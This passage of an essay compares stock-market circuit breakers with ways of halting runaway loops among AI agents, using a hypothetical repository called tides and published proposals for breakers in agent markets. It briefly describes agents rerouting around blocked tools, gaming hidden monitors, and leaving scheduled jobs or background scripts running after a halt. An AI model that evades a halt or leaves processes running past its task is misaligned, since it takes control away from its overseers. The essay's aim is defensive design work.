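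Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices are generally lower and swing more sharply as they approach the threshold. The researchers also found that in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached its nearest threshold, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises.

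The data fit the model, but they are weaker evidence than the model's comparison. Markets tend to be volatile when they fall, whether or not a halt is near, and the US market had a breaker throughout those years. In Chen and colleagues' model, a halt makes investors worse off overall if most of them trade to share risks, but can make them better off if many are speculating irrationally.

China's experience is the most dramatic case against breakers. From January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times:

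- On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, the market halted at 1:12 p.m. It reopened, fell to the second threshold in less than seven minutes, and closed for the day at 1:33.
- On 7 January it halted at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, and closed at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed.

Regulators suspended the breaker on 8 January. It had been in force for four trading days, in which the market lost more than 10% of its value.

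After each 15-minute halt, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from trading until the next day. In the US, the market has to fall another six points to reach the second threshold, and that halt lasts only 15 minutes. The Chinese thresholds may also have been too tight for such a volatile market. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the US research, told Vereckey that China should have wider limits than the US for this reason.

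Jian and colleagues found only part of the expected magnet effect. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but volatility and the probability of a further fall changed little. In a comparison period without a breaker, which included a fall big enough to have tripped one, jumps did not become more likely as the index approached the level where the threshold would have been. Near a threshold, more traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of standing offers stayed about the same. The comparison makes this some of the best evidence for a magnet effect, though the study covers only four days with a breaker.

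### Why studies of halts disagree

The World Federation of Exchanges examined the four US halts of March 2020 and reached a much more favourable conclusion. According to its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective*, returns became steadier after trading resumed, selling pressure eased, and prices became more informative. The federation also found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. It represents exchanges, which operate the breakers and have an interest in showing that they work. It did report one unfavourable result, that traders were more reluctant to make offers after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single share.

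Comparing trading before and after a halt tends to make the halt look more effective than it was, because a breaker trips at an extreme moment, and extreme moments are usually followed by calmer ones. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the March 2020 halts, and thought it would probably have kept working without them.

In a laboratory, researchers can compare markets with and without circuit breakers. For *An experimental study of circuit breakers* (2001), Ackert, Church and Jayaraman set up nine small markets with three sets of rules: closing the market, halting it temporarily, or leaving it alone. Participants traded earlier when the market might close, but neither kind of breaker changed how far prices strayed from the asset's true value or how much profit participants made. This suggests that rushing to trade before a closure isn't always harmful.

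The findings may differ partly because the halts differ. An investor has less reason to rush if the market will reopen in 15 minutes than if it may close until tomorrow. The researchers also looked for different things. Chen and colleagues found rising volatility, Jian and colleagues found jumps without rising volatility, and the federation measured how aggressively people traded. All the evidence from actual market-wide halts in 2016 and 2020 comes from six trading days.

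The design of the trigger probably matters too. Anyone can calculate how far the S&P 500 is from a 7% fall, so traders can all rush to sell before the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that the magnet effect is weaker when halts are triggered by volatility instead of the price level. Traders would also have found Stop Logic hard to anticipate, because it depended on stop-loss orders that they generally couldn't see, and they would have had little reason to fear a five-second pause anyway.

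### Freezing *tides*

The futures exchange could stop all E-mini trading on its own, and the stop-loss orders waiting to sell gave it a precise sign of danger. Traders placed new orders during the pause, and trading resumed only when it could do so near the last price. Other shared environments don't always have these advantages.

The maintainers of *tides* can block all writing in their repository, as an administrator can in a chat channel. In some environments nobody has that power. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes environments by who governs the agents in them. When one organisation runs every agent, it can stop them all. When several organisations share a marketplace under agreed rules, none of them can stop every agent alone, so the rules have to give somebody that power in advance.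 On the open internet there is no central authority. The two helpdesks that answered each other's e-mails had no common administrator who could have paused them both.

Blocking writes also leaves the agents running. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, lists six places where somebody can halt an AI agent:

- the model
- the interfaces to its tools
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
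- the hardware
- the power supply

A halt at one of these may not stop the others. An agent that loses access to a tool may retry, choose another tool or take a different route, much as orders moved to other exchanges when New York slowed down. If *tides* froze, a language-model fixer might try to submit its repair through another repository.

Danger is easier to detect in a marketplace, which has prices and transaction counts, than in a comment thread. The maintainers could use the number of comments, but a burst may come from a lively discussion among volunteers. A false alarm also does more harm when it stops everyone. US exchanges can tolerate 43 pauses a day because each one stops trading in a single stock for five minutes. They have halted the whole market on only a handful of days since 1988.

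The biggest difference is that during the Chicago pause, people and programs that were not part of the selling could enter orders, and the low price gave them a reason to buy. When a comment thread freezes, the helper and the triager only wait. If they save their blocked comments, the exchange resumes within seconds of the restart. If they discard the comments, the exchange ends, but it will start again the next time Ana asks a question because neither bot's rules have changed.

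Suppose *tides* freezes for 15 minutes whenever it gets 30 comments in ten minutes, and the helper and the triager save their blocked comments. They need five minutes to post 30 comments, so each cycle lasts 20 minutes. Over the 60-hour weekend, they post 5,400 comments in 180 cycles. At 5 cents each, the comments cost $270, compared with $1,080 without the freezes. The breaker trips 180 times without ending the loop, and volunteers can't write anything for 45 of the 60 hours.

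A pause can end a loop that depends on temporary conditions. In the earlier retry example, the server never recovered from a four-second surge, even though demand had dropped to 9,000 requests a second and the server could handle 10,000. If all its clients stopped briefly and gave up their refused requests, the load would resume below the server's capacity and stay there. An empty order book is also a temporary condition, so the Chicago pause may have worked for a similar reason. But the gain between the helper and the triager comes from their rules, which a pause doesn't change.

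A careless restart can bring back the cause that a pause removed. If the server's clients saved up their requests during a ten-second pause, they would send 90,000 extra ones when it ended. US exchanges reopen a paused share with an auction, which collects orders and finds one price for them before normal trading resumes. According to Moise, poor reopening auctions were one reason regulators replaced an earlier version of the single-share pauses. The maintainers of *tides* could empty the queues and switch the bots back on one at a time. If the thread stayed quiet with only the helper running and filled up again when they added the triager, they would also have found the loop.

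An administrator who pauses a chat channel would also have to look for activity outside it. Flux, one of the agents in the nine-day relay, had set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash. A freeze on Discord would have blocked the agents' messages but not removed the job, which could have restarted the exchange after the freeze ended.

### Breakers for agent markets

Several researchers have proposed circuit breakers for markets where large numbers of AI agents trade with each other, and their main example of the danger is the flash crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says speed is what distinguishes such crashes, and argues that competition forces firms to use trading agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them.

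In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) conclude that safeguards must be in place beforehand because people will often be unable to intervene in time. They also point out that nobody may be able to see the state of the whole system, since the agents belong to many different owners. They suggest keeping agent markets partly separate from the human economy, for example by giving agents their own currency, so that a crash among agents would do less damage elsewhere. This would limit the harm from a loop but would not stop the loop itself.

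*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a later Google DeepMind paper by four of the same researchers and a colleague, describes a breaker in more detail. Automated monitors would look for signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The first response would be local, such as higher fees or rate limits for particular agents. The last would be to pause all non-essential activity in the market. Full operation would resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

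The graded response makes sense given the market evidence, since a local limit disrupts less of the legitimate work than a full pause. Higher fees would affect only agents that take costs into account, though, and the helper would keep answering whatever the fee. Requiring a diagnosis before restarting addresses the weakness of the 15-minute freeze in *tides*, but it could also make halts long, which gives agents more reason to act before one begins.

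The same proposal would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents to keep them from gaming it. This should also weaken any magnet effect. A simple bot wouldn't race towards a threshold anyway, but a language-model agent that knew a freeze was coming might hurry to finish its work. However, an agent with no warning can't bring its work to a safe stopping point, so a sudden freeze, like a cap, can leave a task half done.

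Agents also delegate work to other agents, so the proposal calls for a record of every subtask an agent has started elsewhere. Without this record, an overseer could stop an agent but leave its subtasks running, just as Ash's background scripts kept running after Ash had finished its part.

These papers offer arguments and analogies, but they don't test a circuit breaker on a population of agents. Their evidence comes from financial markets, where the results are mixed and the conditions are more favourable than in many places where agents meet. An experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could put agents into a simulated marketplace, start a known loop, and compare pauses of different lengths with no pause. They could also vary what the agents know about the threshold, to see whether language models show a magnet effect.

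### A person at the switch

The simplest breaker is a switch that a person can press. It has no threshold, so agents can't rush to act as one approaches, and it can stop loops that nobody foresaw. Wikipedia's administrators use such a switch when they block a faulty bot. However, a person may be too slow to stop some loops in time.

Suppose the person on duty needs five minutes to read an alert, work out what is happening and press the switch. The table shows what several loops and runaway programs would do in that time at their average speeds.

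| Case | Average pace | Activity in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | One round every six weeks | Probably none |
| The helper and the triager | One comment every ten seconds | 30 comments |
| The accounting agent | Over four calls a second | More than 1,200 calls, costing about $4,000 |
| Knight Capital's router | About 1,500 trades a second | About 450,000 trades, losing about $50 million |

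By the time a person could have paused trading, the steepest part of the flash crash would have been nearly over. The E-mini's last drop of 12.75 points took half a second, which is hardly long enough to notice a warning and press a button, let alone decide whether to.

The delay before anyone looks at a loop often matters more than the time they need to react. The label loop in the Gemini CLI repository took perhaps 20 to 30 seconds per round, so a person could have stopped it after a dozen rounds, but its author was asleep and it ran for more than a thousand.

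A switch must also reach everything that needs to stop. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its risk framework that mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems should be "in place and applied". *The Law of Stop* objects that such provisions assume somebody can halt the system from a single point. Cutting the power stops only the machines on that supply. It may also destroy the logs people need to find the cause, and it doesn't undo anything the agent has already done elsewhere.

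People can be more useful for restarting a system than for stopping it. Suppose *tides* automatically freezes for bots after 30 comments in ten minutes and stays frozen until a maintainer reopens it. The helper and the triager would post 30 comments on Friday evening, at a cost of $1.50, and nothing more until Monday. Volunteers could keep writing. The reviewer, the fixer and the updater would also be idle all weekend, which a project that computes tide tables can probably accept. A company whose agents handle customers' payments would need somebody on call to reopen the system.
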